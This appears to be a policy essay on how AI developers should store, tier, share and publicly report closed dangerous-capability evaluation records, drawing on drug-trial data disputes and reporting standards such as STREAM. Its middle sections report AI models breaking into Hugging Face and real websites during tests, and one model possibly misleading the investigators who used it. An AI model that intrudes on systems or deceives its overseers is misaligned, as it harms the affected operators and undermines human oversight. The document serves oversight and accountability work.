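Secrecy can also make people less safe. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, which existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence until somebody could develop a treatment, but this limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues think too much caution got in the way of assessing the risk in this case.

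A developer could make the same mistake. If it wrongly concludes that its model can design a virus that evades DNA screening, and shows nobody the designs, screening companies may spend money on the wrong problem. If the developer is right, those companies need to know what to look for.

Withholding records also creates a political problem, because voters and legislators deciding how strictly to regulate AI companies would rely on those companies' own accounts of the danger. Bostrom, who takes the dangers of information seriously, notes that policies restricting it have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to doubt insiders who say their dealings must stay secret.

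Defenders rarely need records to be published. The laboratories working on type H needed the sequence or the bacteria, and a controlled system could have given them either without putting the sequence online. Screening companies could get the designs relevant to them through the tier for appointed evaluators. For public debate, the score, threshold, method and decision matter more than the transcripts.

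This reply is mostly right about known defenders but weaker for people nobody thought to invite, such as a graduate student who would have noticed the error. It also depends on how fast the system works. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem for the Biosecurity Data Levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, and a developer's scheme needs a similar emergency rule. If a model's test revealed a weakness that criminals were already exploiting, the developer should be able to give affected companies the details within hours, without waiting for a committee.

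### Who decides, and how to appeal

In the RAND scheme, the project's leader assesses the hazards before the work is approved, early in the project, and at the end. Management can then ask a board of internal and external experts for advice, but every decision stays inside the organisation. That may suit a research institute, but an AI developer has much more at stake commercially. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the people who enforce such rules should not be hostile to the scientists or be their patrons.

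A developer's testers should propose a tier for each record, because they know the material best. A small panel should then decide. It should include a specialist in the relevant weapon or attack, the keeper of the archive and at least one outsider whom the company cannot dismiss. Nobody responsible for the model's sales or launch date should have a vote. No record should go into the internal tier without the outsider's agreement.

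Panels like this tend to be slow. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request. Bloomfield and colleagues report that researchers find it difficult or impossible to appeal, and recommend guaranteed deadlines and appeals to an independent body. A developer might promise to decide within 20 working days and to record its reasons in writing, which the applicant could see unless the reasons were themselves hazardous.

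Researchers, evaluators and the developer's own employees should be able to appeal if they think a record's tier is too closed. Government security officials should be able to appeal if they think it is too open. The record should stay closed during an appeal, since release can't be undone. This gives the developer a reason to stall, so the appeal body needs a deadline too, and the power to decide without the developer's arguments if they arrive late.

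No such body now exists for AI evaluation records. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board for pathogen data, which could perhaps take on the biological records. UK AISI or the European Commission's AI Office could host a panel for the rest. Several developers could set one up jointly, which would be quicker, but they would then be choosing the people who judge them.

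### Review and destruction

Every closed part of a record should have a review date and a list of events that trigger an earlier review. A safeguard weakness might come up for review after 90 days, or as soon as engineers have fixed it and confirmed that the fix works on the developer's other models. The panel could review elicitation methods and test items every year, and transcripts every two years. It should lower a part's tier when somebody publishes the same information elsewhere, when defenders have fixed the weakness it describes, or when the developer retires the test and no longer needs to keep its questions out of training data.

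Some records become more dangerous with time. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a technique that is about to become much cheaper. A record that is harmless by itself can also become dangerous once it supplies the last missing piece of information. The panel should therefore check the registered tier for records that need to move to a more restricted one. If researchers could read a record only on the developer's system, closing access will at least prevent new copies, but little can be done once a record has been published.

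Missed reviews need a rule, because without one a temporary restriction can easily become permanent. If the developer withheld a part only for commercial reasons or test security, a missed review could move it down one tier automatically. A missed review of anything withheld for misuse risk should go to the appeal body instead, because automatically lowering the tier of a pathogen design would be reckless.

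The panel should review the internal tier every year and consider whether to keep each record. It makes sense to destroy a record when its danger is not falling and it is no longer much use for checking the result, as with a workable design that two graders have marked independently. Before destroying it, the developer should confirm that no appeal, investigation or legal retention period covers the record, and get approval from the panel's outside member or a regulator. If the member or regulator refuses, the record stays in the internal tier until the next yearly review.

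## Letting outsiders recheck a closed result

A release tier determines who may open a record, but those people can still lack the time, files or permission to find a mistake and report it. Researchers in medicine and economics have checked closed data for decades, and how much they found depended heavily on the terms of access.

### Two drugs rechecked from company files

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran a trial called Study 329. Doctors randomly assigned 275 depressed adolescents to take the antidepressant paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. Keller and colleagues reported in 2001 that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in this age group.

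Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Restoring Study 329* (2015), using the original protocol and the company's own files. On a standard depression scale, patients improved by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and chance could easily explain the differences. Paroxetine did no better than placebo on any outcome named in the protocol. The favourable results in the 2001 paper came from measures not in the protocol. Le Noury and colleagues also counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, against one on placebo. The 2001 paper had reported five such patients on paroxetine, under the heading "emotional lability".

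In AI evaluation terms, most of this was regrading, because new reviewers judged the same patients' records again. They could do it only because the company still had the patients' forms more than 15 years after the trial. A five-year retention rule would have let the company discard them long before anyone asked for them.

GSK showed the team about 77,000 pages of forms through a remote desktop that blocked printing and downloading. The team needed roughly 1,000 hours to read the forms of 93 patients, about a third of the total, and concentrated on those who had dropped out or become suicidal. An AI developer could use nearly the same arrangement for transcripts, though it should expect complaints about the inconvenience.

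Outsiders had much more trouble getting the data on Tamiflu, the flu drug that Roche sells. Governments had stockpiled it partly because of claims that it prevented complications and hospital admissions. Those claims relied heavily on a 2003 analysis of ten trials, eight of which had never appeared in a journal. In 2009 reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for the full data. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have forbidden the reviewers to reveal that the agreement existed. The reviewers refused to sign and did not get the full trial reports until 2013.

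Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published the resulting Cochrane review in 2014. They ignored journal articles and worked from the companies' internal reports, which covered 20 trials of Tamiflu and 26 of a similar drug. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 but made more patients vomit. The reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions.

Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015) later analysed individual patients' data from nine Tamiflu trials, with funding from a foundation that Roche had supported. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those who took the drug went to hospital, against 1.7% of those on placebo. Cochrane's main analysis had counted everyone who enrolled with flu-like symptoms, because doctors often prescribe the drug before they know whether a patient has influenza. Both choices about which patients to count are defensible.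 People outside Roche could not have had this disagreement before the reports came out, because they did not know what most of the trials had found.

### "Available on request"

Most people who want closed data lack Cochrane's reputation and can't spend four years pursuing it. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested how often ordinary requests succeed. They examined about 3,500 articles published by 333 BioMed Central journals in January 2019. In 1,792 of these, the authors had said they would share their data on request. The team emailed all of them, but only 254 (14%) replied and 122 (6.8%) supplied the data.

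A requester with a specific purpose and more patience would probably have done better. Still, the articles were recent, so lost files are unlikely to explain most of the silence. These authors had little to lose by sharing, and an AI developer often has more. A developer's promise to show its evaluation records to "qualified researchers on request" is worth very little without a deadline and a right of appeal.

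### Rooms, repositories and certificates

Institutions that hold sensitive data have more dependable arrangements than emailing the author. One is a secure room where approved researchers work at terminals with no internet connection. The American government runs a network of these rooms for census and tax records, and officials check results before researchers can take them out.

A controlled repository sends data only to people it has approved. The NIH opened the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) in 2006 for studies that link people's genes to their health. Anyone can read the study descriptions. To get individuals' data, a researcher submits a proposal to a committee, and the researcher's institution signs the conditions of use. By the end of 2013, more than 2,200 investigators had obtained data this way and published over 900 papers.

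dbGaP's early history also includes a warning about summaries. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that somebody with a sample of a person's DNA could sometimes tell, from the average results for a group, whether that person belonged to it. The NIH had been publishing such averages openly and moved them behind the application process.

In the early 2000s, the UK's Office for National Statistics devised the test now known as the Five Safes for judging any arrangement of this kind.

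| Element | Question | A possible answer for evaluation records |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | The outsider is rechecking a named result and not browsing |
| Safe people | Will the users follow the rules? | Identity checks, training, and no recent job at a rival developer |
| Safe settings | Does the place prevent misuse? | A terminal without a network connection, on guarded premises |
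| Safe data | How much harm could the data do? | Code names replace pathogen names when the check does not need them |
| Safe outputs | Can the results leave the room? | A trained person screens notes and findings for hazards |

Managers consider the five elements together, so a strict setting can make up for dangerous data. Transcripts of pathogen designs can never be safe data, so nearly all the protection has to come from the people, the setting and the screening of outputs.

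The analogy with statistics is weakest for screening. An official who checks an economist's tables for private information usually has no reason to care whether the economist's theory is right, whereas an AI developer that screens an evaluator's findings is screening conclusions about itself. A government body or an agreed third party should therefore do the screening, with the power to remove hazardous details but not embarrassing conclusions.

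Readers can also rely on a third party that repeats the analysis and tells them only how closely the results match. Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues describe such a service in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (2019). French researchers can analyse confidential tax and company records inside a secure data centre called CASD. They send their finished article and code to cascad, a certification agency. A cascad reviewer gets temporary access to a copy of the researchers' working environment, runs the code on the confidential data and compares the output with the article's tables. The agency then issues a certificate that grades how closely the output matches the tables, and the data never leave the centre.

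This matters because published code often fails to produce the published numbers. In a later study, *Computational Reproducibility in Finance*, Pérignon and colleagues reran the code of 168 teams that had each answered the same six questions from the same trading data. They got exactly the same answers only 52% of the time.

A certificate covers only the calculation, not the steps before it. If an agency had rerun the original analysis of Study 329 on the data as the company had coded them, it would have found the same five cases of "emotional lability" and certified the number. Likewise, a third party could run a developer's grading software on the stored transcripts and confirm a score of 62%, even if the software had wrongly rejected dozens of good answers. Somebody has to read the answers to find errors of that kind.

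### Three levels of access for AI evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that developers could give outside evaluators before releasing a model. Each level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including versions without trained refusals or filters, and read its reasoning | Assertions about the results, including whether any conflict | At least 20 working days |
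| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, change how it samples its answers and see the probabilities behind them | A detailed description of the methods, with the results | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

At AL1, a developer might only answer yes or no when an evaluator asks whether their results agree. OpenAI gave METR such a statement in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. At AL2, the evaluator learns details such as the sample size, the confidence intervals and how often the developer ran a test, and can judge whether the method was sensible. Only at AL3 can the evaluator see what the model wrote. Charnock and colleagues point out that full transcripts can show whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor test.

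They match the three levels to three standards in the EU Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate" access and accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", though they acknowledge that the Code can be read differently. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today, but that AL3 goes beyond current practice. Evaluators often don't get even the 20 days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

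The scale has a drawback for rechecking closed records, because it raises access to the model and access to the records together. An evaluator who wants to regrade a biology test needs the transcripts, the questions and the marking guide, but not the model's internal workings, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues say that a developer can choose different levels for different kinds of access. A developer could therefore give AL3 information with no model access, which would be an easy way to allow regrading. An evaluator who asks only for "AL3" may be refused because the developer wants to protect the model.

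Charnock and colleagues warn that, with wider access, an evaluator working for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another, and a malicious one could use a version of the model without refusals to plan an attack. They suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site document rooms and escorts. They are less optimistic about purely technical solutions such as secure enclaves, which let two parties run a calculation without showing each other their secrets. Current versions need everyone online at once, and such tools are still inefficient for large computations.

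### A proposal for full audits

An evaluator usually tests a model, while an auditor checks whether a company's statements about itself are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI developers need audits as well as evaluations. They think publishing more will not be enough, because many of the important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. The auditors they propose would look at the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

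Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Current audits reach about this level at best, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all the most capable models. At the second, which they set as the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess risk across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. They say that nobody yet has the technology or the organisation to reach the top two levels.

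At the lower levels, a developer could therefore still show its auditors a misleading selection of records, though publishing hashes on the day of each test would make this harder.

Under the proposal, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarise anything too sensitive even for them. The public would get a redacted or summarised report, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version. Auditors would choose their own measures rather than only confirm the company's. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An audit's findings would lapse automatically once their main assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model.

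Several people behind this proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They stand to gain from a larger market for audits, but they are also among the few people who have tried to carry them out. Audits would be voluntary under current American law, but the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo one each year.

### What METR and the government institutes have seen

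In 2025, most outside access was to models rather than records. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. It named the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its partners.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), and UK AISI have seen more of the developers' safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, along with details of their design, the scores they assigned and their documented weaknesses. The institutes used this material to look for ways past the filters. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements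 with the institutes as voluntary, so a developer that disliked the findings could presumably stop cooperating.

Outsiders got their fullest look at a developer's test transcripts after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

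OpenAI chose the period for study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The study did not cover OpenAI's remediation plans or its own investigation. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at list prices. The investigators could ask for datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems. They spoke at some length with nine of the company's researchers. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

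At first OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR objected in a draft that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check for gaps, the team took 100 random messages the models had sent one another on an internal server and looked for the transcript in which each was written. The team concluded that the models in its set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Outsiders rarely have a second record to compare with the first, so developers should provide one where they can, such as billing data or server logs.

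OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the scope and general terms of the work. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The public version begins with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR stands by its findings, but admits that it was also worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it also shows the pressure on an evaluator when the company can choose not to invite it back.

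The investigators had more material than they could read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of only one million tokens (about 750,000 words), and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The team therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis and checked what they could by hand. The model made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. Where security allows, outside investigators should be able to bring in a model from a different developer.

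METR had already published a longer list of what a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder reports that, according to this list, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, they got the interviews and, for a limited period, the transcripts. They could reassess the transcripts but not rerun anything on the model that mattered most.

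### The dismissals at OpenAI

The people METR dealt with at OpenAI included Tomek Korbak, the company's technical contact for the investigation. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues on its safety staff, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI told reporters that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but that the company gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and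 that its work requires a high degree of trust.

Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI told him in conversation, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was her access to an executive's email. She had received this access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

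On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its policies while the work went on, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the rules as they stood. Their main fear is that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

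Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have evidence of serious breaches that it can't fairly publish about former employees, and a company with dangerous records must be able to dismiss people who are careless with them. But the three dispute the charge, and OpenAI has not said publicly what they did. The uncertainty alone could make access worse. METR's investigators depended on employees to explain how OpenAI had assembled the datasets and what else existed, and employees who don't know which answers are allowed will give shorter answers.

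Developers could avoid much of this by writing the rules before the evaluators arrive. The contact person needs a list of what they may disclose, a channel that both sides record, and someone who can answer within hours when they ask about anything not on the list. Korbak and colleagues likewise ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If a developer later accuses the contact person of saying too much, the record would at least show what they said.

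### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports such access, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

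On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published protocols cover matters that had been awkward in the summer, including conversations with employees, disputes and publication.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is the most relevant to closed records because outsiders will check the developer's own tests instead of only running new ones. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The same arrangement could work for dangerous-capability evaluations, but this pilot does not cover them.

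Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert attempts to control them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This agreement is close to the opposite of what Roche offered the Cochrane reviewers. If an evaluator may say that it asked for certain transcripts and did not get them, a developer faces some consequence for refusing.

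Critics say none of this amounts to what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but is glad that OpenAI is doing it at all, with credible partners and without being forced to. That seems about right, since four months is long enough to learn where the records are, while visitors with six days could only partly do so.

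### Which recheck each arrangement allows

A developer that says it has given outsiders "access" may mean any of the arrangements below, and they allow very different checks.

| What the outsider gets | Regrade the old answers | Rerun the same test | Repeat the study with new materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no assertions about results | No | No | No |
| A description of methods | No | No | Helps with the design, but the outsider also needs the model |
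| The model alone, before or after release | No | No, without the original items and settings | Yes |
| Transcripts, items and marking guide in a secure room | Yes | No | No, but experts can judge whether the items suit the question |
| Files from a controlled repository | Yes, for the parts it holds | Only while the developer still serves the model | Yes, with access to the model |
| A third party's report on its own rerun | Only if the third party also marks the answers | The third party can, if the developer kept the model and set-up | No |
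| Embedded staff with full access | Yes | Yes, if the developer kept the model and set-up | Yes |

Of the three, regrading best suits a developer worried about leaks, because a small sample can provide strong evidence. In the invented test with 2,000 answers and a score of 62%, the software marked 760 answers wrong. For the true score to reach the 65% alarm threshold, the software must have rejected at least 60 correct answers, or 7.9% of the 760. If it had rejected 60, an expert who regraded 40 of the 760 at random would have less than a 4% chance of agreeing with every mark (0.921⁴⁰ ≈ 0.037). The expert could do this in a secure room in a day or two, without taking a copy of anything or using the model.

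The expert has to draw the sample, because forty answers picked by the developer prove nothing. Even a clean sample doesn't show whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, and it doesn't narrow the score's margin of error. Addressing those doubts requires a rerun with better tools or a larger budget, or a new study.

Rerunning a hacking test can lead to real break-ins, like those Anthropic found in its own logs. OpenAI has described a similar accident in a test by Irregular, in which a model broke into a real website whose domain happened to match the fictional target's name. A developer that lets outsiders rerun its cyberattack tests should therefore provide isolated machines as well as the files, and have someone other than the testers confirm the isolation before the first run.

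## Publishing what can be said about closed records

Most people, including most legislators and customers, will never read a developer's transcripts in a secure room, so they depend on what the developer publishes about the records it keeps closed.

### The minimum public entry

Libraries and data archives, including Dataverse and dbGaP, routinely keep public catalogue entries for material they cannot release. An AI developer could publish a similar entry for every dangerous-capability evaluation. Each entry needs about eight items, filled in here for the invented virology test.

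| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the developer tested | Knowledge of laboratory work with viruses, as evidence for its biological-weapons threshold |
| When | Test on 3–14 March 2027; release decision on 29 March |
| Model version | Version of 1 March with refusals removed; not the released version |
| Kind of method | 200 questions, each asked ten times, graded by software |
| Result | 62% (95% interval 55–69%), against an alarm threshold of 65% set before the test |
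| What is withheld, and why | 150 questions (test security); 50 questions and 40 transcripts (misuse risk); one prompting method (commercial) |
| Who has seen it | A government institute has read 37 of the transcripts; nobody outside the company has read the other three |
| Next review | Questions and prompting method in March 2028; transcripts in March 2029 |

A reader would learn from this entry that the interval includes the threshold and that the company tested a different version from the one on sale, but none of this would help anyone make a virus. If the developer later destroys part of the record, the entry should stay online, with the date of and reason for the destruction added.

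A developer may prefer to publish a range instead of an exact score. That is reasonable if publishing the exact score would expose a weakness, but wide ranges hide changes between models. If the developer reports only that a model scored between 50% and 65%, its next model could climb from 51% to 64% and the published range would stay the same.

Empty fields are a problem too, because they might mean that a developer never did something or that it would rather not discuss it. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation, collects published test results from many sources. Its paper *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats every absent field as "a claim not made". That is fair for outsiders who work from public documents, but a developer describing its own record can do better. It should fill every field with the information, with "withheld" and a reason,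 or with "not done".

Some evaluators already publish something close to this. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the three OpenAI models tested and describes the test in only a few lines. The test was a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI warns that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled, so the results do not show how the public versions behave. The accompanying blog post reports that two of the models solved the test. The entry provides this information without revealing the route the models took.

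SecureBio reports dates particularly well. It delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access, received updated versions on 6 November and sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so readers can tell that the company had four days to consider the final report.

### How STREAM works

The most detailed standard for publishing results of this kind is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, apply to question benchmarks and similar tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but not to red-teaming or uplift trials.

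| Group | Criteria | What a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would suggest or rule out a dangerous capability; an example question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The versions tested; the safeguards in place; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
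| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what evidence would have changed it; a forecast; the time staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

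Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, because a test graded by experts needs different details from one graded by software. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20 of the 28.

Each criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. On each one, a report scores 0.5 if it includes everything in the minimum part, 1 if it also includes all or most of the full credit part, and 0 otherwise. For example, a report that gives the average score with a labelled confidence interval gets 0.5 for uncertainty, or 1 if it also gives the number of runs. A report on a multiple-choice test that scored 1 on 12 criteria, 0.5 on five and 0 on three would total 14.5 out of 20. McCaslin and colleagues would still consider it insufficient for independent scrutiny, because they require a report to fully satisfy every criterion.

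Only information in the model report counts toward the score. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper, because readers should not have to assemble the evidence themselves. The score also measures only the reporting, so a developer could describe a badly designed test in complete detail and get full marks. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

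STREAM lets a developer leave hazardous details out of its report without losing marks on two conditions. The developer must confirm in the report that it gave those specific details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must provide a statement about them, called an attestation. The developer can omit details this way whenever it reasonably believes that publishing them would be against the public interest, even for criteria that McCaslin and colleagues did not flag as risky.

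A redacted example can often keep much of its value. McCaslin and colleagues made up a test question that asks for a way to enhance a trait of a pathogen, with both the trait and the pathogen blacked out. They also blacked out most of the sample answer but labelled the gaps, for instance as four protocol steps of about 600 words. They put the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader can tell how much detail the test required and that the question was fairly typical in difficulty, without learning any biology.

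Much of the last group needs no redaction. A developer would not help an attacker by disclosing that its staff had two weeks to consider the results, or that three of eight team members disagreed with the conclusion. It could also state before the test which results would raise its risk rating, and give that statement to a third party. Misuse risk is a poor reason for a developer to withhold this information.

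### Scores for real reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

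The companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted in their summary, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and only Google DeepMind left out the human scores. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and had plausibly matched them on the rest.

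No report met the other seven criteria. None contained an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Misuse risk might explain the lack of questions and elicitation details, though OpenAI had published partly redacted questions from a biology test in 2024. It can hardly explain the lack of an account of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

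One of their cases shows how a missing detail can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single correct answer. In SecureBio's recommended format, the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so readers had no way to know that the choice of format might be hiding an improvement.

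Reed and colleagues are not entirely independent judges, since all three helped to write STREAM, but they let the companies' safety teams challenge the scores before publication. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse, although they thought it was improving. Nobody seems to have published similar scores for the 2026 reports, and STREAM still appears to be at version 1.

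The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of the collected results lack at least one set-up detail needed to rerun the test, most often the limit on output length. These are mostly ordinary benchmark results that contain no weapons information, so much of the industry's poor reporting must have a cause other than danger, such as habit or haste.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%. These policies are promises about future conduct, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the companies report their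 tests. But Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a change log, so outsiders cannot tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Public entries for closed records need a change log for the same reason.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 reports are unusually open about the company's doubts. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Someone who read only the threshold result would have missed these caveats, which are the most important part.

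Anthropic also reported in June that METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about a different danger, the automation of AI research. That agreement does not support the judgement about weapons, which Anthropic was less sure of. Readers can easily overlook this mismatch, so a developer should state which conclusion each outside opinion concerns.

The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would earn some credit under STREAM for its human scores and its openness about model versions and grading. Anthropic refers readers to a separate August 2026 risk report for the increased uncertainty that followed the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It labels the public copy of that report "redacted", so readers at least know that a fuller version exists. But an explanation in that report would not count towards the card's score under STREAM's rule about single documents.

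OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests that informed the company's "High" and "Critical" risk ratings and tests run only for additional information, which helps a reader decide which results deserve the most scrutiny. The card also has a change log. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical capabilities, and High for AI self-improvement.

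OpenAI withholds the data for one of its biology tests, Bio-Probe, for a harmless reason. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet published them. From this description, a reader knows where the results came from and can see that 21 is rather few. The need for secrecy ends when an academic publishes a result, and OpenAI could then release that item. In another test, by Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulation. OpenAI can say more about such a test than about one with real pathogens, but the test is less realistic.

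OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. These are those organizations' own tests, not attestations about OpenAI's closed records.

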